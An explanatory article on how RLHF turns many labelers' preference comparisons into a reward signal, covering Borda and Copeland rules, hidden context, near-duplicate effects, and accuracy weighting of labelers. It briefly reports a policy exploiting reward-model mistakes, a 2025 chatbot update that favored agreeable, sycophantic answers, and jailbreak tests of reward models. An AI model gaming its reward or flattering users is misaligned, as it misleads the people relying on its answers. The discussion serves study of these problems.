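# Supervising AI with aggregated human preference labels: labeler incentives, accuracy weighting and robustness

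## How many people's labels become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. RLHF combines thousands of these judgments from many people into a single method of scoring answers, then trains the model further to produce answers that score highly.

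The people who give the verdicts are called labelers, and each verdict is a preference label. The score computed from all their labels is the aggregate. Labelers disagree and differ in skill, and some have reasons to misreport what they think. If a developer gives more weight to the labelers who seem most accurate, the aggregate improves when those labelers are right and honest, but becomes more fragile when they are not.

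### One comparison from start to finish

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources because political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, this becomes a record of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, without the user's reasons.

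Records like this one go into training a reward model, whose job is to score responses. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and putting in a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. They then need an assumption that connects scores to labels. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

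$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose that partway through training the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the Ramaphosa answer is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. Chess rating systems estimate the odds of a win in much the same way, from the difference between two players' ratings. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to both scores would leave the prediction at 0.82, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

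The training loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label that actually arrived:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The user chose Ramaphosa, so the loss is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20, and training widens the gap between the scores a little to reduce it. A surprising label changes the reward model more than an expected one. Had the user chosen Zuma, the loss would have been about 1.70, and training would have pushed the scores in the other direction, between four and five times as strongly.

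Many people's labels become one training signal when these losses are summed over all the labels. The sum does not record who gave which label. If a hundred people compare the two answers and 82 choose Ramaphosa, the loss on that pair is lowest at a gap of $\log(82/18)$, again about 1.5. The gap would be the same whether all hundred were hesitant, each with an 82% chance of choosing Ramaphosa, or 82 were certain of that answer and 18 equally certain of the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats labelers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, even though the fitted scores rank responses much as the Borda count, a classic voting rule, would.

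What remains is to train the policy, meaning the AI model itself, seen as a rule for choosing responses. Its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a model that has already practised on example answers. Developers look for the policy $\pi$ that does best on

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one type of high-scoring answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to the kind that the reward model was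 fitted on. The scores are unreliable for very different answers, and a policy can earn high ones by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

In the ideal case, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives the Zuma answer twice as often as the Ramaphosa answer. With $\beta = 1$, the score gap of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by about 4.5, making it a little over twice as common as the Zuma answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 20 and the Ramaphosa answer becomes ten times as common. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. Real training only approximates the ideal, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization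 (PPO). The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that a response's score equals $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The method, DPO, puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the labels, without reinforcement learning.

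### Supervising outputs that nobody reads

Researchers developed the method because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, and no developer can pay a person to watch all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and systems that played Atari games by showing contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which showed better behavior. The contractors had a task description of a sentence or two and typically took three to five seconds per pair. Their feedback covered less than 1% of what the systems did, and a reward model fitted to it scored the rest. Each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers had no ready-made scoring formula.

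Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on more work, or harder work, than people can check directly. RLHF addresses the "more" part by using a limited set of human judgments in place of judgments on everything else. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to language, with about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to the wide range of requests that customers were sending to OpenAI's models. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields six to 36 comparisons per ranking, on about 33,000 prompts. The team then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and this result did much to make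 RLHF standard.

All of this depends on extrapolation, and Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds: to responses nobody has compared, to prompts nobody has labeled, and to people nobody has asked. Ouyang and colleagues tested the third kind by splitting their labelers into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the left-out labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The drop is small, but all five groups had come through the same hiring process, so the test is weak evidence about the general public. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. The "harder" part of scalable oversight, work that a labeler cannot judge even after reading it, needs other methods,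 such as using AI graders alongside human ones.

### Who the labelers are

Most of the early labelers were contractors. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. Labeling has since grown into an industry. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that one company, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, at rates from about $45 an hour for a video editor to $250 for a dermatologist. Mercor's annualized revenue has passed one billion dollars, according to The Next Web (2026). Much of the work now goes beyond picking the better of two answers and includes writing example answers and detailed grading criteria.

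Contractors mainly want income from this work, and then the next task. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in 2026, follows one contractor, a laid-off content marketer called Katya. Her first project stopped without warning two days after she began. The next offer, to rate chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, and she worked until she had to sleep. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that many of the company's experts feel a responsibility to make the models accurate. Some surely do, but someone in Katya's position also has strong reason to produce whatever keeps the work coming.

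Ordinary users also label answers when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They come for help, and their clicks record whether they liked the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. In April 2025 it added one based on these clicks, in an update it withdrew within days. It said afterwards that such feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that the update as a whole had weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

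Labels also come from voters on public comparison sites. On the best known, LMArena (now called Arena), visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site shares part of the data with the companies that make the models. Voters are unpaid, but they get free access to the newest models and perhaps some influence over later ones. Arena tells them in *$100M in eight months* that they are "guiding AI towards your values". It argues that votes are good because they come from genuine interest. It is plausible that these voters are less lazy, since nobody has to vote. But unlike a bored contractor, a person who votes in order to steer AI has a stake in the result.

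### Questions with a fact behind them, and questions without

In some comparisons, a fact available now or later settles which response was better. For example, anyone can look up that Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma as South Africa's president in February 2018. Software is the clearest case, because a program either runs or fails. At the other extreme, people's preferences are the only standard. No test settles which of two advertising slogans is better, or whether a condolence letter has the right tone.

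When a question has a factual answer, a labeler's accuracy is the share of their choices that match the facts. When it asks for a preference, two labelers can disagree and both report their preferences correctly, so "accuracy" can only mean agreement with a particular person or group. Stiennon and colleagues used their own research team's judgment as the standard for a good summary. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so it would be odd to count the labelers' other 23% as mistakes.

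Real prompts more often call for judgments of preference than of fact. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, and classification and question answering about 18%. Many comparisons also involve both kinds of judgment. The user who chose GPT-4's answer may have cared that Ramaphosa was correct or liked the polite advice to check, and the label doesn't show which. In July 2026 Arena began to rank models by factual accuracy as well as by votes, which at least reports the two separately. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have also spent billions of dollars on having professionals write strict criteria for good work in fields that lack an objective test. A grader can then check a response against these criteria, which are themselves somebody's preferences.

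### Four ways a label goes wrong

Suppose a labeler had marked "Jacob Zuma" as the better answer. That label could have quite different causes, but it would affect the scores equally whatever the cause.

The labeler may believe that Zuma is still president. This is *honest error*, a sincere judgment that is mistaken. Slips of the finger also belong here, as do the effects of tiredness and of the preceding example, which Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists among the reasons a choice may not reveal a preference. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for some error, but it gives mistakes almost no probability when the gap in scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this underestimated human error and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.82 of the earlier example to 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95. Errors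 largely cancel across many labelers if they are scattered, but not if they come from a false belief that most labelers share.

A labeler may also put in *low effort*, for example by clicking on the shorter answer without reading either one, so that the label reflects hardly any judgment. Mint reports that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, and that it requires software that tracks their working time. Pressure to rush can also come from the employer's side. A contractor in bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that slashed the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Habits such as always choosing the shorter answer do more damage than choosing at random, because they push every score in the same direction.

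A labeler who knows that Ramaphosa is president might still vote for the answer that names Zuma, because they are irritated by chatbots that append warnings and hope the next model will drop them. This is *strategic misreporting*, in which a labeler gives a label that differs from their own judgment and expects to gain by it. The gain may be a model closer to their taste, or it may be money, as when a contractor guesses what the reviewer will approve and reports that. Skill doesn't prevent this, since a labeler who understands the system well is better placed to gain from misreporting.

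A labeler acting from *malice* picks the false answer because it is false, and wants a model that misleads other people or fails them. Getting this labeler to report sincerely would not help, since reporting that wish truthfully does as much harm as disguising it. The damage depends on how far one person's labels can move the aggregate. The plain Bradley–Terry loss counts every label equally, so there the damage depends on how many labels the person submits.

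## What the standard aggregate computes when labelers disagree

If 82 of 100 labelers prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match that split exactly by adjusting the gap between the two answers' scores. With three answers, there are three percentages to match but only two independent gaps, since the gap between the first and last scores is the sum of the other two. A divided group will usually produce percentages that no set of scores can reproduce, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and the method of compromise turns out to be a voting rule.

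Suppose ten labelers compare three answers, A, B and C, and report every preference truthfully. Six rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other four rank them B, C, A. Six therefore prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and all ten prefer B to C. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet a reward model fitted to these labels gives B the highest score.

### Borda's rule inside the Bradley–Terry loss

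The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. A scores 0.6 (the average of 0.6 and 0.6), B scores 0.7 (the average of 0.4 and 1), and C scores 0.2 (the average of 0.4 and 0). The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the corresponding election rule in the eighteenth century.

A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by exactly this score, provided that each response can take any score at all and that labelers compare every pair equally often. To see why, write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of labelers who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The slope of the average loss on one pair with respect to $r(y)$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)$, the predicted share minus the observed one. Where the total loss is lowest, these slopes sum to zero over all the alternatives $z$, which gives

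$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The fit may be wrong about any single pair, but it matches every response's observed average win rate. If one response has a higher fitted score than another, it has a better predicted chance against every third response and a better than even chance against the lower-scoring one, so its predicted average is higher. Its observed average, the Borda score, must therefore be higher too.

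| Answer | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda score | Fitted score (C set to 0) | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model predicts from these fitted scores that 58% of labelers prefer B to A, but only 40% do. B's unanimous win over C raised its score above A's. A would have come first if the developer had left C out of the comparisons, even though C had no prospect of winning. This effect also gives the six a motive to understate how much they like B.

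Ernst Zermelo derived the equation in 1929 for tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the result for reward models and worked out its consequences. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, with a weight $\lambda$, to ensure that a best fit exists. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this adds a term $\lambda r(y)$ to the predicted side of the equation without changing the ranking. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers end up using Borda's rule even when they intend to take no position on how to combine people's values.

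Borda is a reasonable rule to end up with. B is nobody's last choice, while four of the ten labelers put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability, since it picks the compromise that no group strongly objects to and marks down answers that split people. That is a considerable advantage for a chatbot that gives much the same answer to everyone. The standard complaint is that Borda favors bland answers that everyone finds moderately acceptable over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This effect may be one reason a model's prose loses its character after RLHF, although other parts of training can also flatten prose.

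### Majority verdicts and the Copeland rule

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and fit the reward model only to the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this because they regard the minority labels as noise. Discarding those labels changes the voting rule, so it is more than data cleaning.

In the example, A now beats both B and C outright, and B beats C outright. The derivation above still applies, with every share rounded to 0 or 1. The penalty on large scores is necessary here, because without it the loss would keep falling as the gaps between scores grew. A response's average win rate is now the fraction of its majority contests that it wins, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The Copeland rule ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, so it ranks A first.

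Copeland always ranks a response first if it beats every other response head to head. It does this by ignoring margins, so A's 6–4 win over B counts as much as B's 10–0 win over C. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the four labelers preferred B. If the question has a factual answer and they got it wrong, dropping their labels removes errors. But if they simply want something different from a chatbot, the developer gives their preferences no weight on any question where they are outnumbered.

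### Aims that the fit cannot see

The reward model cannot distinguish these two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this the problem of *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the labeler is, the instructions they were following and any passing lapse of judgment. Labels that express no preference enter the sum in the same way.

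Their main example is a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so the fitted reward is lower for responses that mention the grant. This spares the majority a small annoyance, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

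The labels don't record how strongly each person prefers one response to another. A response's Borda score can also be written as the percentage of responses that a labeler ranks below it, averaged over labelers, so a strong preference and a slight one have the same effect if they produce the same ranking. In the example with ten labelers, each might have a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. If the six value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the four value B at 1 and A at 0, then social welfare, the average of all labelers' utilities, is 0.94 if the model gives B and 0.60 if it gives A. All thirty labels would be the same if the six instead valued A at 1 and B at only 0.1, while the four valued B at 1 and A at 0.8, but welfare would then be 0.46 with B and 0.92 with A.

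No fitting method can avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly, however many comparisons it receives. Procaccia and colleagues show that the error in the scores can be arbitrarily large, even with just two labelers and two responses. The fit does rank responses by average utility if the differences between labelers are random variation that is equally large for every response. That assumption is plausible for differences caused by tiredness or slips of the finger, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions diverge far more on one response than on the rest. Counting intensity would not always be better, since, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

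They also tested the effect on real labels. In a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, labelers judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. A reward model trained on all the labels does not receive the criterion used for each comparison, so it has to average over the two. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time, but judged helpfulness no better than chance. The model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time.

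The proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, fits a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that labelers applied different standards. In the better of two versions, ranking responses by the low end of their range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The reduction came from this cautious ranking, since without it the same model chose the harmful response 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary single-score model did. The method detects disagreement but doesn't identify who disagrees or what they wanted, and someone still has to decide whether caution is the right way to settle the disagreement in this case.

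### How near-duplicates move the scores

Because a Borda score is an average over alternatives, it depends on which alternatives are in the pool. If a language model adds three paraphrases of A, and the labelers are evenly split between any two of the four versions, each version has a Borda score of 0.54, the average of 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C and 0.5 against each of the other three versions. B's score falls to 0.52 because it now loses 6–4 to four versions of A instead of one. A therefore moves into first place, even though no labeler's preferences have changed.

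This is likely to happen by accident. The responses that labelers compare usually come from a language model, and a model asked the same question many times tends to give a few underlying answers in many wordings. The developer's sampling and filtering determine how many versions of each answer reach the labelers. Someone who contributes responses could also add copies on purpose to tilt the outcome. Exact copies are easy to delete, but near-copies are harder because someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as the same answer.

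Procaccia and colleagues require that adding a near-copy of an existing response barely change any score, and they prove that the standard fit violates this requirement. Their alternative weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the pool, so responses in a crowded region split that region's weight. If the four versions of A split the weight that A had alone, B ranks first again. The researchers tried both fits on answers to a single prompt, using language models in place of labelers. When they added near-copies to one dataset, the standard scores changed significantly more than the weighted ones. The test was small, and the method relies on a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. If that measure rates a correct answer and a subtly wrong one as very similar, each will get less weight than it should.

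### Overruling a unanimous preference

An unrestricted fit always preserves a preference that all labelers share. If every labeler ranks B above C, then B does at least as well as C against any third response and beats C head-to-head, so B has a higher Borda score.

Real reward models lose this guarantee because they have to score responses that no labeler has seen. They can't fit a separate score to each response, so they compute every score from features of the text, using the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and training adjusts only the weights. They prove that a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can then score a response above one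 that every labeler prefers to it, even when the developer has a complete ranking from each labeler. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof, but the theorem holds once that value is corrected.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen in a simpler example with only one labeler. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and the labeler gives them weights of 0.5 and 1. Answer X has one unit more detail than answer Y and the same warmth. Answer Z has 0.01 less detail than Y and 0.01 more warmth. The labeler ranks X first, then Z, then Y. We then fit a reward to these preferences, with a limit on the overall size of its two weights. X differs from the other two answers far more than they differ from each other, and almost entirely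 in detail. The loss is therefore lowest when nearly all the weight goes to detail, which makes Z score slightly below Y even though the labeler prefers Z.

Ordinary training doesn't need an imposed limit on the weights, because disagreement among labelers keeps them small. When labelers split over a pair, a wide gap between the scores raises the loss whichever answer scores higher. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the resulting limit to a budget that goes where there are many comparisons or large differences. A small difference may get no weight even if every labeler agrees about it.

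A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They tailor each counterexample to the model's size, so the theorems show that this kind of flexibility doesn't guarantee success, but they don't establish how often a large reward model fails in practice. Complete agreement is rare among many labelers, so the result matters more where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that all favor the same answer.

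Fitting a linear reward to majority verdicts helps only in part. Ge and colleagues show that the fitted reward reproduces the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can express it, but they prove that no rule based on majority verdicts alone can always respect unanimous preferences. Their own rule fills the ranking from the top down. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This rule meets both requirements if a linear reward could have produced each labeler's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues show how restrictive that assumption is. If three responses sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, so it can express two of the six possible orders and can never put the middle response first.

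They add a correction to each response's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy the requirements. New responses have no corrections, so the researchers also penalize the linear part for every comparison it gets wrong on its own. On a dataset that records which labeler gave which label, this linear part violated unanimous or majority preferences 16.12% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. Hollender and Kraiczy would change the comparisons instead. They prove, under suitable assumptions, that a linear fit respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and spread evenly across all directions. The fit can still violate majority preferences, and no ordinary dataset meets this condition, but developers can aim for it when they choose which pairs to label.

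### From a small gap to a lopsided policy

Policy training magnifies a gap between scores more when the drift penalty $\beta$ is smaller. In the ten-labeler example, B leads A by 0.31. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy gives B about 1.4 times as often as A. With $\beta = 0.1$ it gives B about 21 times as often, so A makes up only about 5% of those responses even though six of the ten labelers preferred it.

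Mistakes in the scores grow in the same way. Refitting with the three paraphrases in the pool puts each version of A ahead of B by about 0.07. The paraphrases moved the gap by about 0.37, which would be easy to overlook in a table of scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, this shift changes the odds between A and B by a factor of about 40, from 21 to 1 in favor of B to nearly 2 to 1 in favor of A. A developer who checks only how well the reward model predicts labels could miss the change.

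### Learning from the comparisons directly

Some of this trouble comes from forcing the group's preferences onto a single scale, which they may not fit. For example, three labelers might rank three answers A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference between them.

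A *maximal lottery* picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing beats it on average. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a one-third chance. When one response beats all the others head to head, as A does with the ten labelers, the lottery always picks that response. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change how often the lottery picks that answer, but adding near-copies can.

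Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to the whole policy. The developer fits a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, without giving either a score. The developer then trains the policy against versions of itself, aiming for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time over those of any other policy. As in ordinary RLHF, the developer adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

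Halpern and colleagues report a welfare guarantee that Gölz and coauthors proved in 2025. It assumes that each labeler's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with steepness $\eta$, where a higher $\eta$ means more consistent choices. The guarantee bounds *distortion*, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare the policy delivers, in the worst case that could have produced the same labels. For large $\eta$, Nash learning has a distortion of at most about $\eta/2$, and no rule that sees only anonymous comparisons can do better. Choosing the Borda winner gives a distortion of at least about $\eta$, and the known upper bound grows with $\eta^2$.

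This advantage concerns the worst case, and the bound gets weaker as labelers become more consistent. In the example with ten labelers, Nash learning would choose A, as majority labels do. If the six who prefer A would be nearly as happy with B, and the other four get no value from A, choosing A yields a welfare of 0.60, whereas Borda's choice would yield 0.94.

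## Weighting labelers by their estimated accuracy

The Bradley–Terry fit, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule all give every labeler the same weight. On questions of fact, this wastes part of what the more accurate labelers know. Accuracy weighting gives more weight to the labelers the developer believes are more accurate. The best weights are easy to derive if every labeler is honest and the developer knows how accurate each one is, but most of the difficulty is in estimating that accuracy.

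### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose five honest labelers judge which of two answers is factually correct. One is right 90% of the time, and the other four are each right 60% of the time. They make their mistakes independently.

A simple majority of the five labelers is right when at least three of them are. When the best labeler is right, at least two of the other four must be right too, which happens 82% of the time. When the best labeler is wrong, at least three of the four must be right, which happens 48% of the time. The majority is therefore right $0.9 \times 0.82 + 0.1 \times 0.48$ of the time, or about 79%. The developer would do better to ignore the other four and follow the best labeler, who is right 90% of the time.

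Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best rule for any mix of skills. Call the answers A and B, and assume that each is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Labeler $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. If A is correct, the probability of the observed votes is the product of $p_i$ for everyone who chose A and $1-p_i$ for everyone who chose B. If B is correct, $p_i$ and $1-p_i$ trade places. Dividing one probability by the other gives

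$$\frac{P(\text{votes} \mid A)}{P(\text{votes} \mid B)} \;=\; \prod_{i \text{ chose } A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\Big/ \prod_{i \text{ chose } B} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A is the likelier answer when this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the developer should pick the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight, where each labeler's weight is the log-odds of being right:

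$$w_i = \ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This rule picks the likelier answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule is right more often. If A was likelier than B before the vote, the developer adds the logarithm of those odds to A's total.

A labeler with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and one with an accuracy of 0.6 gets 0.41. An accuracy of 0.5 gives a weight of zero. An accuracy of 0.4 gives a weight of −0.41, so that labeler's vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

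In the example, the four weaker labelers have a combined weight of 1.62, which is less than the best labeler's 2.20. The best labeler therefore decides every question alone, and the result is right 90% of the time. Even when all four disagree with the best labeler, the best labeler still has a 64% chance of being right. Six such labelers could outvote the best one, but only if they all agreed. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, also by Nitzan and Paroush, shows that the best rule is a simple majority when skills are equal, the top expert alone when that expert's lead is large enough, and a weighted majority in between. An aggregate that follows one person is only as accurate as that person, which is a serious weakness if somebody corrupts them.

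### Checking labelers against known answers

The most direct way to estimate a labeler's accuracy is with golden questions, which are tasks with known answers that the developer mixes in without telling labelers. If a labeler gets $k$ of $m$ golden questions right, the natural estimate of their accuracy is $k/m$. Companies also use the results to decide whom to pay or keep.

Golden questions are expensive because experts have to write or verify the answers. The questions also work much better for facts than for preferences. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe expert checking as the industry's usual method of quality control, but argue that it performs poorly on preference labels because labelers can legitimately disagree with the expert.

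Golden questions are also impractical when the labelers are ordinary chatbot users. These users write their own prompts, so the company can't insert one whose best answer it already knows.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records, where there was often no true answer to check against. They used the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts with a guess about the answers and uses it to estimate how often each labeler is wrong. It then uses those error rates and the labelers' votes to work out the probable answers, and repeats the two steps.

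The table shows four labelers answering five questions. The starting guess for each question is the majority answer, except on question 5, where the labelers tie and each answer starts with a probability of one half.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Cho | Dev | Starting chance of A | Chance of A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 1 | 0.995 |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | 0 | 0.005 |
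| 3 | A | A | A | B | 1 | 0.995 |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | 0.5 | 0.97 |

The *maximization* step estimates each labeler's accuracy from the current guess. Ana matches the guess on the first four questions and gets half credit for the fifth, so her accuracy is 4.5/5, or 0.9. Ben gave the same answers as Ana, so he also gets 0.9. Cho gets 3.5/5, or 0.7, and Dev gets 2.5/5, or 0.5. This step also estimates how often A is the correct answer, which is still half the time.

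The *expectation* step uses these accuracies to update the probability that each answer is correct. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for Ana and for Ben, 7 to 3 for Cho and even for Dev. On question 5, Ana and Ben chose A while Cho and Dev chose B. The odds in favor of A are therefore $9 \times 9$ divided by $7/3$, or about 35 to 1, a probability of 0.97. This breaks the tie in favor of A because Cho and Dev had disagreed with the majority more often on the other questions.

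The next maximization step raises Ana's and Ben's estimated accuracies to 0.99 and lowers Cho's to 0.61 and Dev's to 0.40. Further rounds move the estimates toward 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and no round makes the fit worse. But it can settle on the wrong solution. The labels would be just as probable if every estimated answer were reversed and every accuracy $p$ were replaced by $1-p$. Starting from the majority verdict steers the algorithm toward the solution in which most labelers are better than chance.

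The full Dawid–Skene model gives each labeler a separate error rate for each true answer. The guide to Stan, a programming language for statistics, writes the probability of all the labels as

$$p(y \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_{i} \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{j,k}(y_{ij})$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of questions whose true answer is $k$, and $\theta_{j,k}(y_{ij})$ is the chance that labeler $j$ gives the label $y_{ij}$ on question $i$ when the truth is $k$. This version can handle a labeler who leans toward whichever response appears first. If the labeler picks the first response 95% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse, a vote for the first response multiplies the odds that it is better by about 2.4, while a vote for the second multiplies the odds that the second is better by 12. Dietrich proves in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*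 that weighting by such ratios remains optimal when independent labelers report something other than a vote, such as how confident they are.

### Crowd-BT

The Dawid–Skene model needs several people to answer the same question, but preference datasets often have just one label for each pair of responses. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, gets around this by building accuracy into the Bradley–Terry model. Two labelers can then be compared through the scores of the responses they judged, even if they never judged the same pair. The chance that labeler $k$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

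$$p_k \, \sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2)) + (1-p_k)\, \sigma(r(y_2)-r(y_1))$$

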